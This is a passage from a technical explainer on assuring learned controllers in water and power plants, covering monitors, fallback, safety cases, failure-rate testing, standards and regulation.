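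Verification software therefore calculates bounds that cover many patterns at once, and these can be too loose. Suppose two units each compute how far the level is above 4 m, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero. For levels from 4 to 5 m, a verifier that tracks only the range of each unit calculates that both lie between 0 and 1, so the difference could be anything from −1 to 1. Splitting the levels into halves and checking each separately narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. More splitting narrows it further but takes more time, and with a large network the verifier may exhaust the available computing power before it reaches an answer.

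A successful proof covers only the network. It does not show that the level reading is true, that a closed valve keeps the tank from overflowing, or that the proof covered the right range of inputs. It also no longer holds once the utility retrains the model. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge notable work on provably safe neural controllers but judge that complexity and constant change often rule out rigorous guarantees. Verification looks most promising for small networks that have narrow tasks and are never retrained.

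| Method | What it can establish | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | The plant stays within its limits whatever the controller does | Correct limits, true readings, a backup that works in time | Poorer control while the backup is in charge |
| Barrier filter | The same, with smaller corrections | The Simplex assumptions and a good model of how each command affects the plant | Computing at every step; chattering |
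| Penalties in training | No guarantee; fewer violations in training | A simulator that resembles the plant | Tuning the penalties |
| Network verification | Every input in a stated range gives a permitted output | True inputs, the right rule, an unchanged network | Computing that grows steeply with size; a new proof after each retraining |

The Simplex switch and the float are the better purchase for the town's tank. They protect it regardless of which neural network the vendor supplies next year, and the technician can check the calculations by hand.

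### Keeping learned parts out of the safety system

In large chemical plants and power stations, a safety instrumented system does the job of the tank's monitor and float switch. It is separate protection equipment, with its own sensors, logic and valves, that brings the process to a safe state when the process passes a limit. Engineers therefore have to be able to prove that this system works.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, CISA's joint guidance of December 2025, advises against using language models for safety decisions but does not ban machine learning from safety systems outright. A utility would do well to go further and keep learned components out of those systems altogether. The argument for tolerating an unproven controller is that a proven safety system protects against its failures. If the safety system is also a learned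 model, the utility still has to prove a learned model correct.

CISA issued *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) in April with four other US departments and agencies. Zero trust means that a network grants no access merely because a user or device is already inside it, and that defenders plan as though an intruder has got in. The guide recommends a barrier between control systems and safety systems, so that an intruder in the control systems cannot disable the safety systems. If an intruder does reach the safety network, shutting the process down can limit the harm to financial loss. The advice is not specific to AI, but it suits learned components well because it assumes that any part may become a threat to the plant.

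Simple limits may miss some dangers, such as a harmful combination of temperature, pressure and chemistry that builds up while each reading looks normal. A learned model might detect this earlier than a fixed alarm. The plant can use such a model safely if the model can send a shutdown request but can never cancel or delay a shutdown. The plant is then no worse protected than before when the model misses an event. False alarms would still stop the plant needlessly, which is why the town's detector was not worth connecting to the pump.

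In the joint guidance, CISA suggests that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed set points to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. Adding a detector to the set points is sensible, but replacing them would be a mistake because the protection would then depend on training data that can drift or be poisoned.

### One-way links, vendor access and permitted commands

The joint guidance encourages one-way export of data. A plant can enforce this most strictly with a data diode, a device whose hardware carries data in only one direction. An intruder who takes over the office server cannot send anything back through the diode, even with every password. A firewall can enforce the same rule in software, but someone can misconfigure it. CISA also recommends sending only the features or summaries a model needs, through a staging area where staff can audit what leaves.

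The town could export minute-by-minute levels, flows, pump states and valve positions this way, which is all its anomaly detector needs. Data sent back needs a separate, much narrower route. The forecaster's daily schedule is 24 numbers, one for each hour, so a small gateway could accept exactly 24 numbers within a fixed range and discard everything else. The zero trust guide treats removable media as a significant route of attack into isolated systems and recommends strict control over who may use them, which would apply if staff carried the schedule across on a memory stick instead.

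Vendors often ask for a permanent connection to maintain their products. CISA notes that attackers have exploited this kind of unrestricted remote access. The guide recommends a single hardened entry computer (a jump host) with a second proof of identity at login, recorded sessions, and access that expires. If the town's vendor needs twelve two-hour sessions a year, the connection is open for 24 hours a year instead of 8,760. An attacker inside the vendor's company could wait for a session, so the town should also restrict what the vendor can reach during each one.

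Operators need an exception for emergencies. CISA insists on short-lived, strictly audited accounts that let staff in quickly when normal access fails.

The plant can also limit which commands it accepts from each component. The zero trust guide describes read and write permissions for individual data points inside a PLC. The town might set them as follows.

| Component | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
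| Anomaly detector | Exported levels, flows, pump and valve states | Nothing in the plant |
| Language-model assistant | Manuals and an exported alarm list | Nothing in the plant |
| Demand forecaster | Past consumption and weather forecasts | 24 hourly pump settings, within a fixed range |
| Valve controller | Level and flows | Valve position, within limits on range and speed |

None of these components may change an alarm limit, the level at which the pump stops, or the PLC's program. An attacker who hijacks the valve controller can therefore misuse only that valve. These permissions do not replace the monitor, because opening the inlet and keeping it open are both permitted commands, and together they will flood the street unless something also checks the level.

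Many older controllers cannot enforce such permissions or even tell one user from another. CISA suggests adding external protection, such as a gateway in front of them. For data sent over a network, the guide prioritizes verifying that messages are genuine over keeping them secret. Digital signatures are generally safer than full encryption in a plant because readings can still get through after a certificate expires.

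### Falling back to conventional or manual control

A monitor that takes over from the learned controller needs a fallback that can run the plant, possibly for weeks. The joint guidance tells utilities to set thresholds at which they return to non-AI systems, and to include bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident procedures. The town's old control rule, which starts the pump at 3.5 m and stops it at 4.6 m, would be an adequate fallback. The PLC could revert to this rule if the valve controller sends no new command for 30 seconds, or if the level leaves the range from 2.0 to 4.8 m. If the rule fails too, the technician runs the valve by hand.

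The handover can also cause problems, because a controller that has just started has no record of the plant's recent behavior. When Sha and colleagues install new software, they address this by first giving the new controller live readings and recording the commands it calculates without using them. The old controller hands over only when those commands have settled. The town could also run its learned controller this way for several months before letting it control the valve, which would give staff a record of what it would have done.

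Fallback depends on working backups. CISA advises utilities to back up each controller's logic, list of inputs and outputs, and startup values, and to keep licensed copies of the engineering software on site to reload these backups. Some devices allow only incomplete backups, and others allow none. CISA warns against using historian data in place of proper backups. It recommends regularly testing the backup files on separate equipment or, if none is available, comparing them with the code in the running controllers.

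People also need to rehearse. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that grid staff may never perform some high-impact tasks in their whole career, yet must stay able to do them. The zero trust guide sets a minimum of one test a year for incident response plans. The town would lose almost nothing by switching to the old rule one morning a month, and would find out whether anyone had broken it without being noticed.

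### What these designs cost

Every margin takes away some performance. The town's tank loses very little, because the space above 4.915 m holds only 17 m³, about 12 minutes of typical summer demand. A smaller tank would lose much more. With a floor area of 20 m² and the same inflow, the water would rise 0.35 m before the valve shut, so the monitor would have to switch at 4.6 m, which is the controller's target level. The town would then have to buy a faster valve or run the tank lower. The Boeing 777 also gives up some performance, since its better controller has to stay within the conditions that the older design can handle.

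A monitor can also switch control needlessly. If it handed control back as soon as the reading fell below 4.915 m, ripples on the water could make it switch at every ten-second check and wear out the valve motor. Waiting until the level has fallen to 4.7 m prevents this, but if the town draws 3 m³ a minute, the backup then stays in control for about 14 minutes each time. A monitor can also block actions that would have been safe, as Xia's gate did with some requests close to the voltage limit.

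Staffing is the hardest requirement for small utilities to meet. The zero trust guide assumes close cooperation between plant engineers, IT architects and security specialists, but a town with one part-time technician doesn't have these staff. CISA acknowledges that tools for tracking every device and separate environments for testing software updates can be too expensive. The town should therefore begin with the float switch, fixed limits in the PLC, and a vendor connection that stays off except by appointment, because these need the least attention once they are in place. It can add a data diode later, when it has data worth exporting.

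The joint guidance also advises utilities to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before they buy an AI system. The tank's old start-and-stop rule already keeps the water between 3.5 and 4.6 m. On a single tank, the learned valve controller probably would not save enough in pumping costs to pay for its software, the monitor, the extra limits and the rehearsals.

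## Evidence that a learned component is safe enough

If the town buys the learned valve controller anyway, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough to switch on. Assurance means giving that person good reasons for the decision. A safety case presents those reasons as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so a case written for this town's tank and pump does not cover another town's.

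ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, has developers construct the safety argument before they collect data and build the model, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). This order makes sense because a team that trains the model first may end up arguing from whatever evidence it happens to have. Worked examples are scarce. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application. They work for Siemens' railway business and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, so they would have been well placed to hear of one.

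### A safety case for the valve controller

The town's main claim could be that the tank floods the street less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, with the learned controller in service. The town has to choose that limit because tests don't measure how many floods residents will tolerate.

The claim must also state the conditions it covers. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that railways adopt an idea from self-driving cars and define an operational design domain for every AI system, which is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. One factory's domain for a model that inspects welds limits image brightness, image rotation to 30 degrees either way, and any shift of the part to 5 millimetres. The valve controller's domain might specify the present pump, a net inflow of at most 6 m³ a minute, a level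 between 2.0 and 4.8 m, and a valve that closes within 60 seconds.

There are at least three hazards: a flood, an empty tank, and pressure surges from rapid valve movements. Each needs its own argument, and the table sketches the one for floods.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The list of causes is complete | Past incidents; a review by operators and an outside engineer | A cause that nobody thought of |
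| The controller rarely drives the tank towards the brim | Simulation and months of supervised running | Conditions that the tests did not include |
| The PLC closes the valve in time if it does | Arithmetic; timed valve closures | A stronger pump or a worn valve since the last check |
| The PLC receives the true level | Regular measurements by hand | Sensor drift between checks; a forged reading |
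| The float switch stops the pump if the PLC fails | Monthly lifts of the float | A float that sticks between tests, or that somebody has tied down |
| Nobody has altered the model or the limits | Signed files; access logs | A dishonest insider; a compromised vendor |

An attack differs from a fault because it can defeat several of these steps at once. Suppose the level reading is badly wrong one hour in 1,000 and the float is stuck one hour in 100. If the two faults are independent, they coincide one hour in 100,000. An intruder who forges the level reading and ties down the float causes both failures together, so multiplying their probabilities no longer gives the chance that they coincide. The intruder has to break into the control network and also climb the tank, and that difficulty is what protects the town. The safety case should therefore record what access each attack needs.

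The safety argument depends mostly on the PLC and the float, not on the neural network. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar argument for cars, in which a separate monitor detects that the AI has failed without warning and triggers a safe state. The argument then depends on trusting the monitor instead of the AI, so it helps only if the monitor is easier to check. At the tank, the PLC and the float are easier to check than the neural network.

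Safety cases are prone to bias, even when laid out in a table, because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the component is safe. A vendor writing its own case also has a financial reason to keep the last column short, so the town should ask somebody outside the vendor to fill it in.

### Integrity levels and test accuracy

IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail, using four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. It limits dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously, and the chance of failing when called on for functions that respond only when needed, such as an emergency stop. At SIL 4 this chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 (*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, 2022). Lefebvre Renard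 and colleagues give examples from the Copenhagen Metro, where door control is SIL 3 and the interlocking that keeps trains apart is SIL 4.

Engineers choose the safety integrity level (SIL) from the consequences of failure, treating the control system as a black box. Braband and Schäbe conclude that a neural network doing a safety task needs the same SIL as any other equipment doing it. They also suggest that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it, but this is too lenient because people often follow wrong advice.

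Vendors usually quote accuracy instead. Typical targets are 80% to 99%, which Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say is far short of what the integrity levels require. Accuracy also doesn't show how errors are spread over time. The valve controller issues one command a minute, so at 99% accuracy it would issue about 14 wrong commands a day. Scattered through the day, they might do no harm. If they came in a row while the tank was filling at full speed from 4.6 m, the tank would overflow in just over 13 minutes.

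To meet the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the controller, which issues one command a minute, could issue at most one dangerous command in 6 million. A test on 10,000 independent commands with no dangerous error would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 3,300 is dangerous, which could still mean a dangerous command every 56 hours.

### How long a test would have to run

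The direct way to demonstrate a failure rate is to run the system and wait. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this chance must be no more than 5%, so T has to be at least −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, upper limit | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | In years |
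|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,200 |

If the controller fails once during the test, the SIL 1 figure rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. For SIL 4, Braband and Schäbe give the same figure as the table, but for SIL 1 they ask for 3 million hours, ten times what that level's upper limit implies. Testing on one tank would take too long to reach even the lower figure.

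A hundred towns with the same controller could collect 300,000 hours in about four months, but those hours can be combined only if the towns' tanks, pumps and habits are alike, and four months would miss most of the year's weather. Retraining is a worse obstacle. If the town retrains its controller every month, each version runs for about 730 hours, and a month without failures shows only that this version fails less than once every ten days.

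The model also has to share the failure allowance with the hardware. IEC 61508 treats ordinary software as deterministic and relies on careful development to keep design errors to an acceptable level. It reserves the hourly limit for random failures. Braband and Schäbe argue that a learned model behaves statistically, so its errors should count toward that limit. If the sensor, PLC and valve account for 6 of the 10 failures allowed per million hours, 4 remain for the model, and demonstrating that rate takes 750,000 hours, or 86 years.

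Braband and Schäbe propose analysing the model mathematically instead. Their example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measurement. If the measurements in each group are normally distributed, the chance of error can be calculated from how many standard deviations the dividing line is from the group's average. Keeping errors below one in 6 million requires about 5.1. But a year of minute-by-minute data contains only about half a million readings, far too few to check whether the distribution is still normal that far from the average. Braband and Schäbe themselves call the example academic because it assumes that the true distribution is known.

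The town can make the claim practical to test by splitting it in two. Suppose the learned controller drives the tank towards the brim less than once in 1,000 hours, and the float switch fails to stop the pump less than once in 100 times. If they fail independently, the tank floods less than once in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating the controller's part takes 3,000 hours, or about four months, and the switch's part takes 299 lifts of the float without a failure, whereas testing the whole claim directly would take 34 years. Doing all the lifts in one week would not reveal a float that sticks after months of disuse, so the town would also need the manufacturer's records. Because each part has a 5% chance of being wrong, confidence in the combined claim is only about 90%.

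This arithmetic does not cover attacks, because it is valid only if future conditions resemble those in the test. Running for 300,000 hours without incident is evidence about how the component copes with pumps, weather and residents. An attacker who finds one combination of readings that holds the valve open can supply it immediately and repeatedly.

Testing can therefore support a modest claim about the learned controller under the conditions tested, and a stronger claim about the simple protection behind it. Testing alone cannot establish even SIL 1 for a model that changes every month. Attack testing can show which attacks failed and how much access the attackers had, but those results cannot be turned into a failure rate.

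### The standards in December 2026

The edition of IEC 61508 in force dates from 2010 and mentions AI mainly as a way of correcting faults. It marks this use "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4, and *AI at work* (2021) reports that it is neutral at SIL 1. Elsewhere, the standard describes AI as an efficient way to predict and correct faults. Braband and Schäbe read the "not recommended" rating as a warning about systems that reconfigure themselves unpredictably after a fault, though people sometimes take it as a ban on AI above SIL 1. Their reading would not apply the rating to a neural network used as the controller itself. It fits the wording, but it means the standard has no rules written for such a network.

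The standard's ordinary tables of development methods do not fill the gap. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* argues that methods for preventing and removing faults in programmed software differ too much from those that suit learned models, and suggests new tables for each kind of AI. For example, engineers check that their tests run every line of a program, but a single input can run nearly every line of a neural network's code, so full code coverage is almost no evidence that the network is correct.

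The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of IEC 61508. Voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026, although IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still lists it as in development. The new edition sorts software into technology classes, based roughly on how far existing safety methods can deal with it. In the 2025 draft published as BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the first part applies to class I, and to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft scope of the software part, also from BSI, lists classes II and III without that condition. A buyer should wait for the final text before relying on either draft.

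The draft also requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, so the town's analysis would include the tied-down float. For protective measures, it refers them to the IEC 62443 series on industrial control system security. Under IEC 62443, engineers divide a plant into zones and give each a target security level, from 1 for casual misuse to 4 for a skilled attacker with ample resources. The learned controller's computer could have its own zone. But a well-defended zone can still contain a model that somebody poisoned before the town bought it, and the security levels do not convert into failure rates.

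ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, published in January 2024, is a technical report and sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. The town's tank has conventional protection around an AI controller, which is by far the easiest of the three to justify.

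TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. According to BSI, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it together, and it will also discuss how security threats affect the safety of AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the part with the requirements, which is for use alongside existing safety standards, as a project. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The third edition of IEC 61508 may therefore appear before TS 22440, which it depends on for class II software.

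ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has documents on AI security. TS 104 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, TR 104 128 is a guide to securing them, and TR 104 048 covers the data supply chain. They are useful for drafting a vendor contract, but they concern security and do not specify how often the town's valve controller may fail.

### What the joint guidance asks for

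CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend the ETSI documents while acknowledging that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT and that standards for OT are lacking. Their own guidance is the nearest substitute, and it is voluntary. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, how to develop it securely and what staff need to learn.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and settle who controls the data, what the vendor must disclose and how the product fits older equipment.
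3. Establish governance and assurance, with named responsibilities, regular audits and staged tests.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely, because humans remain responsible for functional safety.

The principles form a good checklist for a buyer. In their worked example of a maintenance tool for a generator, the agencies set measurable goals before purchase: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs, and data traffic that never takes more than 80% of the network's capacity. They give no such numbers for safety, so each utility has to set its own thresholds for falling back to conventional systems. An experienced power company can probably do that, but a town with one technician will be tempted to accept the vendor's thresholds.

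### The suppliers' bright line

A fixed rule would spare small utilities some of this work. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* proposes a "bright line" that sorts systems by the harm their failure could do. The control-system suppliers who proposed it met under the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, and the paper is not an official position of the group's parent society.

| Criticality | Examples in US regulation | Generative AI | Conventional machine learning |
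|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | High-impact grid systems; safety-related nuclear systems | Guides an operator, who decides | May take control |
| Middle | Medium-impact grid systems; nuclear systems "important to safety" | Informs an operator, who decides | May act alone |
| Lowest | Low-impact grid systems; the rest of a nuclear plant | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The suppliers distinguish the first row from the second, but generative AI needs a human decision in both. The permission that matters changes between the second and third rows.

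There is a good case for fixed limits. A regulator can check whether a language model has write access to a breaker far more easily than whether it is "safe enough", and the suppliers say that companies hesitate to invest without clear rules. Fixed limits also make it harder to hand over control gradually. The briefing describes imaginary grid operators who do this through steps that don't look reckless individually: they find an AI tool helpful, come to depend on it, and finally let it operate breakers because it has been faster and less prone to error than they are.

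This line is poorly placed because it lets conventional machine learning take control even in advanced safety systems, although a wrong forecast from conventional machine learning caused the fictional overload in the briefing. The suppliers' history of nuclear plants also undermines their reliance on determinism, because complex software had made full proof impractical before language models arrived. By the early 2010s, the ordinary control software in those plants had grown well beyond 20,000 lines, which some engineers consider the limit for formal proof, and the companies that ran the plants offered performance testing instead.

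Rating each system separately is another weakness. A single town's pump controller has low criticality, but a faulty update could reach 200 towns on the same day. Products also combine the two kinds of AI, such as when a language model explains a learned forecaster's output, and it isn't obvious which column applies.

The briefing describes a better basis for a rule. For certain extremely high-impact systems, engineers enclosed complex digital controllers in a simple logic device that they could test completely. A rule could require such a device around any component that acts on dangerous equipment, whether developers wrote, trained or prompted the component. Compliance would be just as easy to inspect, and the rule would still apply if vendors renamed their products.

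### Testing in stages

The agencies recommend starting with quick, simplified tests, then moving to more realistic equipment outside the plant, and only then to the plant itself. For the valve controller, that sequence might have six stages.

**Historical data.** The town can replay last year's readings and see what the learned controller would have done. Replay is nearly a full test of a forecaster, because a forecast doesn't change the outcome it predicts, but it is a weak test of a controller. The recorded water levels resulted from the old rule's commands, so they don't rise if the learned controller opens the valve too far. Replay therefore catches little besides absurd commands.

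**Simulation.** In a simulated tank, the water level responds to the controller's actions, and engineers can add burst mains, frozen computers and heatwaves that the town has never had. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than the real tank can cover 300,000 hours of operation in less than two weeks. Those hours are not equivalent to 34 years of real experience, because a simulator whose pipes never leak cannot show how the controller handles a leak, however long it runs.

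**Hardware in the loop.** Engineers next connect the real PLC and a spare valve motor to the simulated tank. This exposes late messages, numbers in the wrong units and a motor that takes 90 seconds instead of 60. The agencies note that virtual controllers can speed up testing that doesn't need to model physical effects. However, a virtual controller won't reveal mechanical wear, such as worn gears.

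**Adversarial testing.** A team then uses the test equipment to try to make the tank overflow by forging readings, altering the training records or tampering with an update. Attackers who know the design are far more effective than random interference, so the team should have the model file. The useful result is the least access with which the team caused an overflow.

Mathematics can support this stage. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant K, which limits how sharply the output can change:

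‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖

If K is 2 percentage points of valve opening per centimetre of level, a reading that is 5 cm wrong can move the valve by at most 10 points. The largest valve movement the team causes with a small false reading is a lower bound on the worst case, and K gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are far apart, the team may have missed worse attacks. K limits the error in each command, but small errors can still add up over an hour.

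**Running without authority.** The controller now receives the same live readings as the operators, but the old rule still moves the valve. Staff log every large disagreement between the controller and the rule and decide which was right. A full year would cover each season once. This has the same limitation as replay, because the controller's commands still don't affect the water.

**Limited authority.** Finally, the controller moves the valve, at first only between 30% and 70% open and only while a technician is on duty. Each PLC override counts as a failure, even if no water spills. About 3,000 hours without an override would support a claim of fewer than one override per 1,000 hours, for that range of valve positions and those hours of the day. Widening the range or the hours requires a new test.

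Before each stage begins, the town should write down what counts as passing. Otherwise it is likely to adjust the test if the result is disappointing.

### Drift, withdrawal and incidents

The evidence becomes less reliable over time once the controller is in service. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider it feasible to detect when data no longer resemble the training set, using methods that range from statistical tests to the model's own uncertainty. Deciding what to do next is harder, because retraining can mean changing the operational design domain and repeating the validation, which is slow and costly.

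Averaging is often enough to reveal slow drift. If the town's daily demand has a standard deviation of 100 m³ and each day's error is independent, the 28-day average has a standard deviation of about 19 m³. An alarm set at three times that, 57 m³, would usually detect the bottling factory's growing demand around the eighth week, when the tank is ending the day 0.4 m low.

If the pump, valve and sensors are unchanged, a retrained controller needs new evidence only for its step in the safety case.

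The town also needs to agree in advance on criteria for withdrawing the controller. It could return to the old start-and-stop rule after three overrides in 30 days, after any reading outside the operational design domain, or whenever the installed model file fails its signature check. If the controller does cause one override per 1,000 hours, three or more would occur by chance in about one month in 27. Such a false alarm would do little harm, since the old rule runs the tank well. Anyone on shift should be able to withdraw the controller, but only an engineer who has found the cause should be able to bring it back.

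CISA and ASD's ACSC tell utilities to add both attacks on AI and ordinary AI failures to their incident response plans. The town's plan could be one page naming who switches to the old rule, who saves the model and its logs, who calls the vendor, and which earlier version is known to be good. The agencies also encourage utilities to share information about AI incidents voluntarily. Such reports would help with the hardest doubt in the safety case, the cause nobody thought of, because another town may already have encountered it.

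### Binding law

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Requirements for these systems include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. The EU has postponed the start of these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

It is not always clear which components count as safety components. The recitals to the Act as adopted in 2024, which guide its interpretation, describe them as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. They list water pressure monitoring as an example and exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. A detector that warns of an overflowing tank would probably be high-risk, while similar software sold only to spot intruders would not. The valve controller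 is harder to classify. The tank needs some form of valve control to function, which suggests the controller is excluded, but the Act's definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property. A European utility would need legal advice on this.

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains that following IEC 61508 did not give a product a legal presumption of conformity, because IEC 61508 was not a harmonised European standard, although a manufacturer could still cite it as support.

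NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers energy, drinking water and waste water, mostly for organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. These organisations must manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The duties apply to a learned component as to any other software, but they cover only its security, not the quality of its forecasts.

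In North America, the NERC CIP standards are mandatory security rules for the bulk power grid. They rank systems as high, medium or low impact, and the suppliers' bright line uses the same ranking. The rules focus on equipment whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. They would normally cover a learned controller in a major control centre, but might not cover a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand, even though a bad forecast can leave too few power stations running. They do not apply to water systems. If the invented town is in the United States, none of these three laws requires it to present a safety case before it switches on the valve controller.
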